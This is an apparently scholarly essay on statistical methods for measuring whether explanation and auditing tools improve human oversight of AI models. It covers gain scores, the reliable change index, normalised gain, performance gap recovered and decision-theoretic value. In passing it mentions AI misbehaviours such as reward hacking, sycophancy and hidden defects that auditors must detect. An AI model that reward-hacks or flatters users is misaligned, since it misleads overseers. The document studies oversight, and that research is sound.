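Collins (1996), in *Is reliability obsolete?*, thought that Williams and Zimmerman had clarified the reliability of gain scores but doubted that reliability is relevant to measuring change. She imagined a group in which everyone changes by the same amount and is measured by a test with no error. The test would record each person's change perfectly, but the usual formula would not show it to be reliable, because everyone changed equally and the formula depends on differences between people.

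In their reply, *Commentary on the Commentaries of Collins and Humphreys*, Williams and Zimmerman largely agreed, but they corrected one detail of Collins's example. With no error, the formula divides zero by zero, so the reliability is undefined. Any random error, however small, makes it exactly zero, so her point still holds. They added that the same is true of a single test when everyone who takes it has the same true score. They concluded that classical test theory had never defined reliability in a way that matches what people mean by precision.

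*A Note on Simple Gain Score Precision* (1999) advises researchers not to correlate gains with other variables in a population where the gains have low reliability. A statement about one person's gain can still be precise, because its precision depends on the size of the error in that person's scores. Professional standards have been slower to separate reliability from precision. Karatoprak Ersen, Lee and Yarbrough (2025) note in *Reliability of Difference Scores Obtained from Nested Data* that the main American testing standards call for the reliability of difference scores whenever someone interprets and acts on them. They add that an index of absolute change is more appropriate when nobody intends to rank people.

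Given these distinctions, critics and defenders of change scores disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. They hardly disagree about estimating a tool's average effect, since Overall recommends the same covariate adjustment for randomised experiments as Cronbach and Furby. Gu, Emons and Sijtsma (2018) argue in *Review of issues about classical change scores* that the negative beliefs about change scores are wrong when examined at the suitable level, and they are right about averages.

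Critics and defenders disagree about whether change scores can show who benefits most, and the answer depends on how reliable change scores are in actual studies. The critics have the stronger case for most oversight data, because the tests are short and the two scores measure nearly the same skill. The defenders' formulas also do not remove regression to the mean, which can make weak reviewers seem to gain most even when change scores are fairly reliable.

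### What one reviewer's scores can show

For a claim about one person, the relevant figure is the size of the error. Clinical psychologists use a rule called the reliable change index to decide whether a patient has changed by more than measurement error would explain. The change counts as reliable if it exceeds

1.96 × SD × √2 × √(1 − r),

where SD is the standard deviation of the baseline scores and r is their reliability. SD × √(1 − r) is the standard deviation of the error in one score, and √2 allows for the error in the other. Maassen, in *The Reliability-Weighted Measure of Individual Change as an Indicator of Reliable Change*, explains the logic as a significance test on a single person. If the true change is zero, the person has a 5% chance of passing the threshold by luck, or 2.5% in the direction of improvement.

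The threshold is high even for reasonably reliable tests. *The Efficacy of a Group Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for War-Affected Young Migrants* used a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 11.37 and a reliability of 0.80. The standard error of a difference was 7.19, so a participant's score had to change by more than 14 points to meet the threshold, when the average score was about 21.

In the running example, the threshold is 1.96 × 2.45 × √2 × √0.625, or about 5.4 points out of 20. The reviewer who went from 14 to 17 gained only 3. An average reviewer starts at 15, so even a perfect score would fall short. With 80 answers in each condition, the threshold would fall from 27 percentage points to about 13, and the same improvement from 70% to 85% would pass. Extra rounds of testing also help. Willett reports in the Harvard summaries that one or two more measurements can greatly improve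 the reliability of individual change.

The index still works when all the reviewers are equally skilled and the reliability is therefore zero. The standard deviation of the scores is then 1.94, all of it error, and the threshold is still 5.4 points. But the standard deviation and the reliability must describe the same population. If a researcher combined the 1.94 from this uniform group with a published reliability of 0.38 from a more varied one, the threshold would drop to about 4.2 points and too many reviewers would be classed as changed. *Estimating individual health-related quality of life changes in low back pain patients* recommends checking how the verdicts change with different estimates of both figures. Evans (2025), in *Modelling the CTT RCI (Reliable Change Index)*, is increasingly convinced that the way people use the index is suspect.

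Pulling each person's change towards the group average, much as Lord proposed, may well give the best guess about that person's true change, but much of the evidence behind that guess comes from other people. Maassen shows that using this estimate in the index without correcting the standard error to match can reverse a person's classification. If the change scores have a reliability just below 0.5 and the group's average gain is three times the threshold, someone who has reliably got worse by the ordinary rule can be classed as reliably improved.

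Practice or an easier second set of answers, rather than the tool, could also produce a reliable change. If an employer tests 40 reviewers with a useless tool, about two will show a reliable change by luck, typically one for the better and one for the worse. The therapy trial sensibly compared the proportions of reliable change in the treated and untreated groups, and the proportions did not differ significantly.

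An employer deciding who may review alone needs to know how accurately each reviewer works with the tool, so improvement is probably the wrong thing to measure. A single score measures that accuracy with less error than the difference between two scores.

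## Ceilings and the practice of dividing by the room left

A reviewer who already judges 19 answers out of 20 correctly can gain only one point, however good the tool is. This is a ceiling effect: scores near the top of a scale bunch together and stop reflecting changes in skill. A common remedy is to divide the improvement by the largest improvement the baseline allows. Physics education researchers have used this measure, called normalised gain, since the 1990s, and AI safety researchers now use the same formula under several names. The measure makes results comparable across baselines only if the tool removes the same share of everyone's errors, and it becomes unstable when the baseline contains few errors.

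### How a ceiling hides a real effect

Suppose reviewers have to name the hidden defect in a model, so blind guessing rarely succeeds. A tool multiplies everyone's odds of success by 1.5, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Reviewers who start at 50% accuracy will reach 60%, but those who start at 90% will reach only 93.1%, and those who start at 98% only 98.7%. If 20 reviewers who start at 98% each judge 20 models with the tool and 20 without it, the tool will add, on average, fewer than three correct judgements in 400.

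Scores also vary less near the top. The variance from chance in a score out of 20 is 5 when reviewers are right 50% of the time, 1.8 at 90% and about 0.4 at 98%. This makes the averages more precise, but the effect shrinks faster than its standard error. If the judgements are independent, the tool's effect is about 2.9 standard errors from zero for reviewers who start at 50%, 1.6 at 90% and 0.7 at 98%.

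Because scores vary less near a ceiling, a tool that pushes everyone towards full marks can make reviewers seem more alike even if their skills remain as far apart as before. *Adult Lifespan Cognitive Variability in the Cross-Sectional Cam-CAN Cohort* describes a simulation in which every test score above 33 was set to 33. This lowered the mean and badly distorted the variance, but affected the median less.

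A ceiling can also create a false difference between novices and experts. Suppose novices start at 50% accuracy and experts at 90%, and the tool multiplies the odds of a correct decision by 1.5 for both. Novices gain ten points and experts about three, so the tool seems to help novices more. If the same people get harder cases, on which novices start at 10% and experts at 50%, novices rise to 14.3% and experts to 60%, so the tool seems to help experts more.

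Embretson (1996), in *Item Response Theory Models and Spurious Interaction Effects in Factorial ANOVA Designs*, derived this result in general form. When two groups gained equally in underlying ability, their raw scores often showed unequal gains, and the test's difficulty determined the direction and size of the false difference.

The novices who start at 10% are close to a floor, where a test is too hard to show much improvement. In accept-or-flag tasks, guessing puts the floor much higher, at 50% if half the answers are faulty. In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw only the model's answer scored barely above this floor.

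Researchers may disagree about whether a ceiling explains a study's failure to find an effect. *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor* (Šimkovic and Träuble, 2019) describes a dispute over a psychology experiment by Schnall, in which people who had seen words about cleanliness judged moral transgressions less harshly. A replication found no difference, and Schnall pointed out that many of its participants had given the maximum rating. Other researchers reanalyzed the data using rank tests, models designed for cut-off scores, and analyses that excluded the extreme ratings, but none of these methods recovered the effect. One of the researchers simulated data with a similar ceiling and estimated that the replication still had a 70% to 84% chance of detecting the original effect.

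In Šimkovic and Träuble's simulations, stronger ceilings and floors generally made estimates of group differences more biased and less certain. In designs with two factors, such as tool and experience, ceilings and floors hid both the overall effects and the differences between groups. Occasionally an estimate became both more biased and more certain, which is worse because the narrow confidence interval makes the biased estimate look reliable.

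### The case for normalised gain

The physicist Richard Hake popularised normalised gain in a 1998 survey of 62 physics courses with 6,542 students. Hake, in *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort*, defines it as

g = (post − pre) / (100 − pre),

where pre and post are a class's average percentages before and after the course. A class that goes from 44% to 63% gains 19 points out of a possible 56, so g is 0.34.

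Hake wanted to compare classes that began with very different levels of knowledge. Using g was reasonable for this purpose, because well-prepared classes have less room to show what they have learned as a raw gain. He found that g did not correlate with a class's initial average, whereas the raw gain and the final average did. All the lecture-based courses had a g below 0.3, while most courses with more active teaching had a g between 0.3 and 0.7.

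The formula has a simple meaning in terms of errors. It equals one minus the error rate after the course divided by the error rate before it, so a g of 0.34 means that 34% of the errors have gone. Navarrete, Giaconi and colleagues (2024), in *Another reason why normalized gain should continue to be used*, turn this into a model of learning,

Y = X + (1 − X)F,

where X and Y are a person's true initial and final knowledge on a scale from 0 to 1. The learning rate F is the share of unfamiliar material that the person picks up, and the model assumes that it does not depend on X. For an oversight tool, F would be the share of a reviewer's errors that the tool removes. This seems plausible for a tool that exposes one type of fault, if that type makes up the same share of everyone's mistakes. It is less plausible if experts have already eliminated the easy mistakes and the tool mainly helps with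 those.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, applies the formula to the prediction test for simulatability, using explanations that language models give of their own answers. Their Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) is

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without),

where accuracy is the observer's share of correct predictions. An NSG of 1 means that explanations make prediction perfect, 0 means that they don't help, and a negative value means that they mislead.

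In one of their tasks, a model reads a patient's profile, says whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. The observer then predicts its answer for another patient, whose profile differs in at most two features. The second patient also comes from the dataset, which avoids the medically inconsistent profiles that artificial edits can produce. The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 such pairs, 1,000 from each of seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. Five language models served as the observers. (Whether they predict as people would is a separate question.)

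Explanations from all 18 models helped. Raw gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and normalised gains (NSG) from 11.0% to 36.5%. For Gemma 3 4B, for example, observers' accuracy rose from 70.4% to 81.2%, or 10.8 points out of a possible 29.6. Averaged over models, NSG was 6.0% on moral dilemmas and 42.8% on diabetes. Even so, about 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, left all five observers wrong.

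Explanations written by other models that had given the same answer did nearly as well as a model's own. For the three GPT-5 models, NSG was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with those from other models. Most of the gain therefore doesn't require a model to have special knowledge of itself, although a model's own explanations did slightly better in every model family.

Normalising made little difference to the ranking of the 18 models, because their baselines were all between 63.8% and 74.6%, but it reversed the order of some close pairs. For example, Gemini 3 Pro had a slightly larger raw gain than Gemini 3 Flash (8.1 points against 7.8) but a smaller normalised gain (28.4% against 30.8%), and their confidence intervals overlap on both scales.

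### One result on three scales

The choice of scale matters much more when baselines are far apart. Suppose a tool takes novices from 50% to 60% and experts from 90% to 93%. The table adds a third measure, the change in log-odds, which is the natural log of the odds with the tool minus the natural log of the odds without it.

| Scale | Novices | Experts | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gain | 10 points | 3 points | Novices |
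| Normalised gain | 0.20 | 0.30 | Experts |
| Change in log-odds | 0.41 | 0.39 | About equal |

The scales disagree because each defines an equal benefit differently. Experts who benefited as much as novices would gain ten points on the raw scale and reach 100%. On the normalised scale, they would lose a fifth of their errors and reach 92%. On the log-odds scale, their odds would rise by half, from 9 to 13.5, and they would reach 93.1%. They actually reached 93%, which is far below the raw-scale figure, slightly above the normalised figure and almost equal to the log-odds figure.

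An employer who wants to know where the tool prevents the most mistakes should use the raw gain. With equal workloads, the tool prevents ten mistakes per hundred cases among novices and three among experts. A claim that the tool works better for one group in some sense other than the number of mistakes prevented needs a reason to prefer one scale over the others.

*Buy three but get only two* describes Loftus's 1978 distinction between interpretable and uninterpretable differences between groups. A difference is uninterpretable if it could result from equal effects on an underlying skill that is nonlinearly related to the score. The difference between the novice and expert figures is uninterpretable in this sense. If the tool had taken experts from 90% down to 85%, all three scales would show that it helped novices and harmed experts. Etkin and colleagues found a reversal like this. A change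 of scale cannot explain it, but regression to the mean can.

Raw gains sometimes agree with the normalised and log-odds scales. In the NSG experiments, the three weaker observers started at 65% to 68% and gained about 11 or 12 points from explanations, while the two stronger ones started at 78% to 79% and gained about 5. Mayne and colleagues suggest that a high baseline leaves less information to extract. The stronger observers also gained less on the normalised scale (about 0.23, against 0.33 to 0.36) and in log-odds (about 0.33, against 0.55 to 0.59), so lack of room does not fully account for the difference under either adjustment.

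### Where normalised gain goes wrong

Dividing by a small number magnifies noise. If 20 novices and 20 experts each judge 20 cases in each condition, and the judgements are independent, the novices' normalised gain of 0.20 has a standard error of 0.06. The experts' gain of 0.30 has a standard error of 0.17, because it depends on how many of a few dozen errors disappear. The experts' apparent advantage of 0.10 could easily be due to chance.

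Mayne and colleagues warn that the variance of NSG grows when the denominator is small, so a meaningful evaluation depends on the choice of observer, related questions and dataset. With 7,000 pairs and plenty of room for improvement, their own intervals are narrow, about 34% to 39% for Gemma 3 4B.

Smaller studies are less precise. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) tried to improve explanations by deleting the parts of a question that the model's explanation had not credited, then asking again. They used 100 questions for one model and 86 for another. For the first model, NSG rose from −0.08 to 0.21, but the 95% interval around 0.21 ran from 0.00 to 0.47, or from no benefit to almost half of the possible improvement.

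The problem is worse for individual reviewers. Someone who goes from 19 points out of 20 to 17 has a normalised gain of −2, and two colleagues must rise to full marks to cancel this out. Someone who starts with full marks has no defined gain. Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, note that an individual student's normalised gain can be as low as about −32 but cannot exceed 1.

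Researchers also calculate the group's figure in different ways. Suppose that one reviewer goes from 10 to 15 out of 20 and another from 18 to 17. Their individual gains are 0.5 and −0.5, which average zero, but their average score rises from 14 to 16, which gives a gain of 2/6, or 0.33. A variant called normalised change divides losses by the baseline score instead of the room left, and gives an average of 0.22. Nissen and colleagues found correlations of at least 0.93 between the three methods across courses, but they had first removed students with implausibly large losses. They add that few researchers say which version they used. Hake's version and NSG both use average scores, which is safer.

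Averaging individual gains can also mislead because luck in the baseline score affects both the numerator and the denominator. For example, two reviewers might each have a true score of 15 out of 20 and use a tool that removes a fifth of their errors, so each can expect to score 16 with it. At baseline, one is unlucky and scores 12, while the other is lucky and scores 18. If both then score 16 with the tool, their gains are 0.5 and −1, which average −0.25, although the true gain is 0.20. Calculating the gain from the average scores, 15 and 16, gives the correct 0.20.

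Navarrete and colleagues prove that this bias is zero or negative under their model, and that a larger sample does not remove it. Measurement error also creates a correlation between baseline and individual gain, even when the true learning rate is unrelated to prior knowledge. The version that uses group averages approaches the right value as the sample grows.

They offer this to defend normalised gain against Nissen and colleagues, who had called it biased in favour of well-prepared students. In data from 4,551 students in 89 science and mathematics courses, Nissen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between a course's initial average and its normalised gain. The comparison between men and women also depended on the measure. Men started with higher averages in 41 of 43 courses. They gained more than women in 33 courses on the normalised scale, but in only 22 when the researchers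 divided the gain by the standard deviation of the scores (Cohen's d).

The defence does not seem to explain this finding. In Navarrete and colleagues' model, measurement error produces a negative correlation, but the observed correlation was positive. The data were also course averages, where much of the luck in individual scores cancels out. A better explanation may be that well-prepared students really do learn a larger share of new material. Navarrete and colleagues mention an earlier reply that similarly argued that the study had ignored students' reasoning ability. Nissen and colleagues treat Cohen's d as the fairer measure, but standard deviations shrink near a ceiling, so d isn't a neutral standard there.

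The formula also assumes a maximum score of 100%, which may be impossible to achieve. Suppose 5% of the answers in a study's key are wrong, so a perfect reviewer would score 95%. The experts who went from 90% to 93% then gained three of a possible five points, or 0.60 instead of 0.30. The novices' figure rises only from 0.20 to 0.22.

In the NSG experiments, the maximum was below 100% because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues asked two models each question many times and calculated the NSG of an ideal observer who always predicts the most common answer. It was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The measured NSGs were almost equal, at 35.6% for Qwen and 34.9% for Gemma, but they were 46% and 38% of the maximum. The rational agent of Guo and colleagues differs from this ideal observer in that the agent can use only the information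 on display.

A normalised gain depends on what observers could see at baseline. Qwen 3 0.6B had the lowest NSG of all 18 models in the main experiment, where observers already knew its original answer. When the researchers withheld that answer from the baseline, the model had the highest gain in its family. Qwen 3 0.6B nearly always gives the same answer, so observers learned a lot from seeing one example. Some of the room for improvement at baseline also existed because observers often predicted a change of answer where none occurred. For one observer, explanations cut the rate of this mistake from 35% to 18%.

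### Better scales and harder cases

The log-odds scale has some theory behind it. In item response theory, a branch of psychological testing, the chance of a correct answer depends on both the person and the question. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each person an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, and sets

log-odds of a correct answer = θ − β.

If a tool raises a reviewer's ability by 0.41, it multiplies the odds of success by 1.5 on every case, easy or hard. An equal benefit of this kind produced the false differences between novices and experts, and the model recovers it. Taking the log-odds of a group's average score, as in the table, is exact only if all cases are equally hard and all members of the group are equally able.

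Embretson recommends item response models for comparing effects between groups. Morse and Johanson extended the idea to questions with several possible scores, such as ratings. They found that raw totals produced too many false differences between groups under some conditions, and that scores from an item response model produced fewer.

Item response models typically need more people than oversight studies recruit. Aliyev, Backhaus and colleagues, in *Comparing the Weighted Gain Score and a Rasch-Based Approach*, cite recommendations of about 150 to 200 participants or more. In this 2026 study of medical education they tested a simpler measure from their own group, the weighted gain score,

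WGS = (post − pre) × (pre / µ),

where µ is a constant, set to 50 by default. A student who goes from 40% to 70% scores 30 × 0.8, or 24.

The researchers compared it with the change in Rasch ability for 170 students who answered nine questions before and after learning about goitre from a lecture or a video. The two measures correlated at 0.93, and both showed that students with traditional learning habits gained more from the lecture than students who preferred digital media. In simulated data for 1,000 students, the correlation was 0.92.

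The correlation of 0.92 is weaker support than it appears, because the simulated students guessed every answer with a 50% chance of success and learned nothing. It shows only that the two formulas process the same random scores in similar ways. Changing µ didn't affect the study's conclusions, but it couldn't have, because µ multiplies every score by the same factor. The weighting is also hard to justify, because a student who goes from 10% to 90% and one who goes from 80% to 90% both score 16, and a student who starts at zero scores zero however much they improve. The study gives oversight researchers little reason to adopt the measure.

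A more practical way to work in log-odds is to fit a logistic regression to the individual judgements, with terms for the tool, the reviewer and the case. Šimkovic and Träuble recommend models from this family against ceiling effects, and they want researchers to calibrate a measure before relying on it. In their simulations, simply converting scores to log-odds worked well for one common type of bounded score, but less well when the transformation did not match the data.

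Rasch and logistic models have their own assumptions. The simple Rasch model assumes that the tool helps equally on all cases. A tool that exposes arithmetic slips but not false claims helps on only some cases, so its average effect depends on the mix of cases. In accept-or-flag tasks, the model also has to allow for guessing.

A reviewer who gets every case right could have any ability above a certain level. The Rasch model has no finite estimate for that reviewer's ability, and no other model can recover information that the test did not collect. Harder cases can provide that information. In a task where guessing rarely succeeds, the tool's effect is easiest to detect when reviewers without it get roughly half the cases right. Where guessing alone gives 50% accuracy, a baseline of around 75% leaves room for the tool to raise or lower accuracy.

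Researchers should find difficult cases in a pilot with different reviewers. If they instead ran the study first and kept only the cases the control group got wrong, they would be selecting partly on bad luck, and regression to the mean would distort the comparison. Using only difficult cases also limits what the study can show. If reviewers at work already handle 98% of cases correctly, a ten-point gain on difficult cases shows that the tool can help, but it is weak evidence of how many mistakes the tool would prevent in an ordinary week.

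### Performance gap recovered

Research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, uses a fraction of the same form. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the experiments of Burns and colleagues (2023), in which a small model stands in for the human supervisor. Researchers train the small model on correct labels and then train a large model on the small model's imperfect labels. They also train a large model on correct labels, to see how well it can do. The performance gap recovered is

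PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak),

where "weak" is the score of the small model, "weak-to-strong" that of the large model with imperfect labels and "strong ceiling" that of the large model with correct labels. If these scores are 60%, 70% and 80%, PGR is 0.5.

PGR's maximum is a measured score rather than an assumed 100%, so PGR avoids part of the problem with noisy labels. But the measured ceiling also contains error and can even fall below the baseline. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid when the small model outperforms the ceiling model. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) found that differences in PGR between weak supervisors offered no meaningful insight, and reported accuracy instead.

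In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour. They measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closed. They combined several benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that fails to improve on even one of them scores zero overall. The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. The same percentage can represent very different numbers of points, because each benchmark has its own baseline.

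Wen, Qiu and colleagues used PGR in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* to score AI agents searching for better ways to train a strong model on weak labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23, while the agents reached 0.97 within five days. The researchers had chosen their pair of models partly because the gap between them was large, which keeps the denominator from getting too small. They then tried a method with a PGR of 0.78 on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, where it added half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they did not get a strong enough signal out of the model.

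## Comparing the improvement with what was attainable

Normalised gain measures an improvement against a perfect score, which may be unattainable. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, prefer to compare people's scores with the best expected score attainable with the information the participants had. Guo and colleagues apply the same idea to explanations. The comparison can show, sometimes before a study begins, that a task leaves too little room for a tool to improve decisions. But it requires a good estimate of the best attainable score, which is hard to get for the long, varied texts that overseers of language models have to judge.

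### What a decision problem contains

Hullman and colleagues take their definition from statistical decision theory. A decision problem has an uncertain state of the world, a set of possible actions, and a scoring rule that gives a score to each combination of action and state. It also has a signal, which is whatever a person sees before acting, and a joint probability distribution over signals and states. The prior is the probability of each state before anyone sees a signal.

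In the running example, the state is whether an answer is faulty. Six of the 20 answers are faulty, so the prior probability of a fault is 0.3. The possible actions are to accept the answer or flag it. The scoring rule gives one point for a correct judgement and none for a wrong one. The signal is the question and the answer, plus the reasoning trace for reviewers who have the tool.

The best attainable score is that of an ideal reasoner, who knows all these probabilities, updates them by Bayes' rule and always takes the action with the highest expected score. With no signal, the ideal reasoner accepts everything and scores 14. Now suppose reviewers can't look anything up, and the only useful clue in the text is an internal contradiction. Five answers contradict themselves, and four of those are faulty. Two of the other 15 are also faulty. The ideal reasoner flags the five, where the probability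 of a fault is 0.8, and accepts the rest, where it is 0.13. That gives 4 + 13 = 17 correct judgements.

The best expected score with this information is 17 points. Reviewers who improve from 15 points to 16 therefore gain half of what was attainable, although their normalised gain is only 0.2. A reviewer who accepts a faulty answer that contains no contradiction has made the right decision but had bad luck. Hullman and colleagues similarly point out that taking an umbrella because rain was forecast isn't a mistake just because the day stays dry.

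The definition suggests four possible causes when a reviewer falls short of the ideal. The reviewer may believe that faults are much rarer than they are (prior loss), or may overlook the contradiction (receiver loss). A reviewer who notices the contradiction may still underestimate how strongly it points to a fault (updating loss), or may conclude that the answer is probably faulty and accept it anyway (optimisation loss). An explanation that highlights contradictions would mainly reduce receiver loss. All four diagnoses assume that the reviewer understood the task.

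### Could the participants have known what to do?

Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers can't call participants' decisions flawed unless the participants had enough information, in principle, to work out the best decision. They checked this in 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. In 39, the task had a right answer, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in human decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information, and 3 of those 10 did so in only some of their conditions. Another 4 reported too little detail to tell. Only 7 of the 39 clearly used the same scoring rule to pay participants and to judge them.

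These counts involve some judgement. Two of the researchers divided the studies between them and discussed the difficult ones. The figure was 6 of 35 in an earlier draft, which Hullman describes in the blog post *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024). But even if all 4 unclear studies had passed, 25 of the 39 would still have failed.

In a typical flawed study, people might decide whether to book flights with the help of a model that predicts delays. They see the model's confidence, but the researchers don't tell them how common delays are, and the confidence figure is too vaguely defined to make up for this. Participants who also see explanations follow the model's wrong advice more often, and the researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance, even though participants had no way to work out when following the model was the best choice.

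Scoring rules create a similar problem. A reviewer who thinks missing a fault is three times as bad as a false alarm should flag any answer with more than a 25% chance of being faulty. If researchers score the reviewer on accuracy, which is highest with a 50% threshold, the reviewer's sensible caution will look like poor judgement.

The review's criticisms apply much less to estimates of the tool effect. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised experiment can show that an AI system raised accuracy even if nobody told participants the prior or the scoring rule. Vague instructions add noise, because participants fill the gaps in different ways, but random assignment still makes the groups comparable.

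Some researchers leave such details out because people at work don't have them either. Hullman replies in the post that people bring different goals and beliefs to an experiment than to their jobs, so vagueness doesn't make the experiment realistic. This seems right, but real overseers rarely know how common faults are, so telling participants this may make the task easier than it will be in practice.

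### Three values of an explanation

Guo and colleagues turn these ideas into three quantities. Write R for the expected score of an ideal reasoner, with a subscript for what the reasoner can see: ∅ for nothing beyond the prior, X for the full material of each case, and H for only the decisions that people made without the explanation. Then

R_∅ = max over a of E[u(a, s)]

R_X = E over x of { max over a of E[u(a, s) | x] },

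where a is the action, s the state, u the scoring rule and x the material of a particular case. In the first line the reasoner picks one action for every case, and in the second the best action for each. R_H has the same form as R_X, with people's decisions in place of x. B stands for the average score that real people achieve.

| Value of the explanation | Formula | Running example |
|---|---|---|
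| Theoretical | R_X − R_∅ | 17 − 14 = 3 points |
| Human-complementary | R_X − R_H | 17 − 15 = 2 points |
| Behavioural | B with explanation − B without | 16 − 15 = 1 point |

The theoretical value is the most that anyone could gain by using the material well instead of relying on the prior. Researchers can estimate it before recruiting participants if they have cases with known answers. If the value is close to zero, the task can't show whether an explanation helps people use the material.

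The human-complementary value leaves out information people already use. Suppose that reviewers without the tool flag five answers, three of them faulty, and score 3 + 12 = 15 points. An ideal reasoner who saw only their flags would follow them and also score 15, so R_H is 15. R_H can also exceed the reviewers' own score. If they flag twelve answers, five of them faulty, they score 12, but the ideal reasoner would notice that most of their flags are wrong, accept everything and score 14. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly distinguishes an AI model's value on its own, which rises with its accuracy, from its value to an assisted person, which depends on what it adds to that person's knowledge.

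The behavioural value is the tool effect. It can be negative, and it can exceed the theoretical value if people start below R_∅. The suspicious reviewers could gain two points just by learning how rare faults are. Guo and colleagues treat such a result as a sign of a badly designed task.

### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

None of the formulas for R_X mentions the explanation. Guo and colleagues prove that it makes no difference to an ideal reasoner, as long as it is a function of the input x and the model's output ŷ. Call the explanation z. Anyone who knows x and ŷ can in principle calculate z, so seeing it changes no probabilities:

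p(s | x, ŷ, z) = p(s | x, ŷ).

The reasoner therefore takes the same actions and gets the same expected score. In the wine example from the beginning, the attribution bars follow from the five measurements and the model's prediction, so they add no information for someone who already knows how measurements and predictions relate to quality. The same argument applies to the prediction itself if the reasoner sees everything the model sees. Hullman concludes in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that the upper limit on performance depends on the task, not on the interpretability method.

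People can still benefit, because they don't extract all the information in the material. A highlight helps someone who reads quickly and misses contradictions. Someone who has the right beliefs but chooses erratically can compare the model's reasons with their own and follow the model when they match. But an explanation can't help someone who has no idea how the evidence or the model's outputs relate to the truth, unless it directly indicates how likely the model is to be right.

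The proof works for a heatmap of a known classifier, where the input and output determine the explanation. It fits less well when an auditor looks for a hidden defect, because the auditor doesn't know which of several possible models they are examining. Two models can produce the same text from different internal activity, so a tool that displays this activity can provide information that the text does not contain. When it does, the tool raises the attainable score, and an estimate of that score from the text alone would be too low.

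### Fake hotel reviews

Guo and colleagues apply the three values to two well-known experiments. One comes from Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), which asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Half the reviews were genuine ones from TripAdvisor, and half were fakes written by crowd workers. A simple classifier got 87% of the test reviews right. Each condition had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews.

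| What participants saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The AI's label | 61.9% |
| The label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The label and a heatmap of important words | 72.5% |
| The label and a statement that the AI is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

In the re-analysis, heatmaps raised accuracy by 0.10 over the label alone (95% interval 0.07 to 0.13), and showing similar reviews raised it by 0.08. These are large effects for this field. However, Lai and Tan had also tested a heatmap that highlighted random words, and it raised accuracy by 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10). Random highlights carry no information about the review, so they serve as a placebo, and most of the real heatmap's effect must come from something other than which words it highlights.

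The likely source is that participants followed the AI more often. They agreed with it on 78.7% of reviews when they had the real heatmap and on 73.4% when they had the random one. A person who follows an 87% accurate label 78.7% of the time, with no idea of when it is wrong, can expect to score

0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 0.712.

Participants with the real heatmap scored 72.5%, barely more than the calculated score. The same calculation gives 67.3% for the random heatmap, so the difference in how often people followed the AI could explain the whole advantage of real heatmaps over random ones. The published figures give little evidence that the heatmaps helped participants spot the AI's mistakes.

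Whether this task was a good test depends on the baseline. Guo and colleagues use guessing from the prior, which gives 50% accuracy because half of the reviews are fake. Their figures imply a theoretical value of about 0.5, which leaves plenty of room for explanations to help. In an earlier re-analysis of the same experiment, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) used the better of two simple policies, always following the AI or always following one's own judgement. Always following the AI gives 87%, more than any group achieved, and even an ideal reasoner who knew both the AI's label and the person's own guess would do only slightly better. They concluded that the experiment was poorly suited to showing that people and AI can do better together than either can alone.

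For oversight, the higher starting point is more relevant, because people who accept every AI output catch none of the AI's mistakes. A tool that moves people from 62% towards 87% by making them more likely to agree with the AI may be useful to a business, but it doesn't help them detect errors.

### Beer reviews, book reviews and law school questions

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had noticed the same weakness in several earlier studies, where explanations brought people closer to the AI's accuracy but the AI would have done better alone. They therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. It correctly classified 84% of the beer and book reviews as positive or negative and got 65% of a set of questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT) right. The three experiments involved 1,626 people, with about 100 in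 each condition. For the reviews, participants earned a bonus if their accuracy exceeded 90%, which they couldn't achieve by copying the AI.

The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, which is a demanding baseline because confidence already hints at when the AI might be wrong. On beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right. With the AI's answer and confidence they got 89%, better than either the person or the AI alone. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer, they got 88%. None of the explanations significantly improved on confidence alone in any of the three tasks, even when one of the researchers had written them by hand.

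For beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, which the averages hide. This could happen on the LSAT questions because the researchers had prepared an argument for every option, and participants saw the one supporting the AI's answer even when that answer was wrong. For book reviews, where most people could see the AI's mistakes for themselves, highlights instead improved accuracy by about 5% on the cases the AI got wrong.

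In the re-analysis of the two review tasks, Guo and colleagues estimate effects between −0.02 and 0.01. They also find that nearly all the explanations contained almost no information about the right answer beyond what people's decisions already reflected. They say that researchers who had checked this first could have predicted that the explanations would not work.

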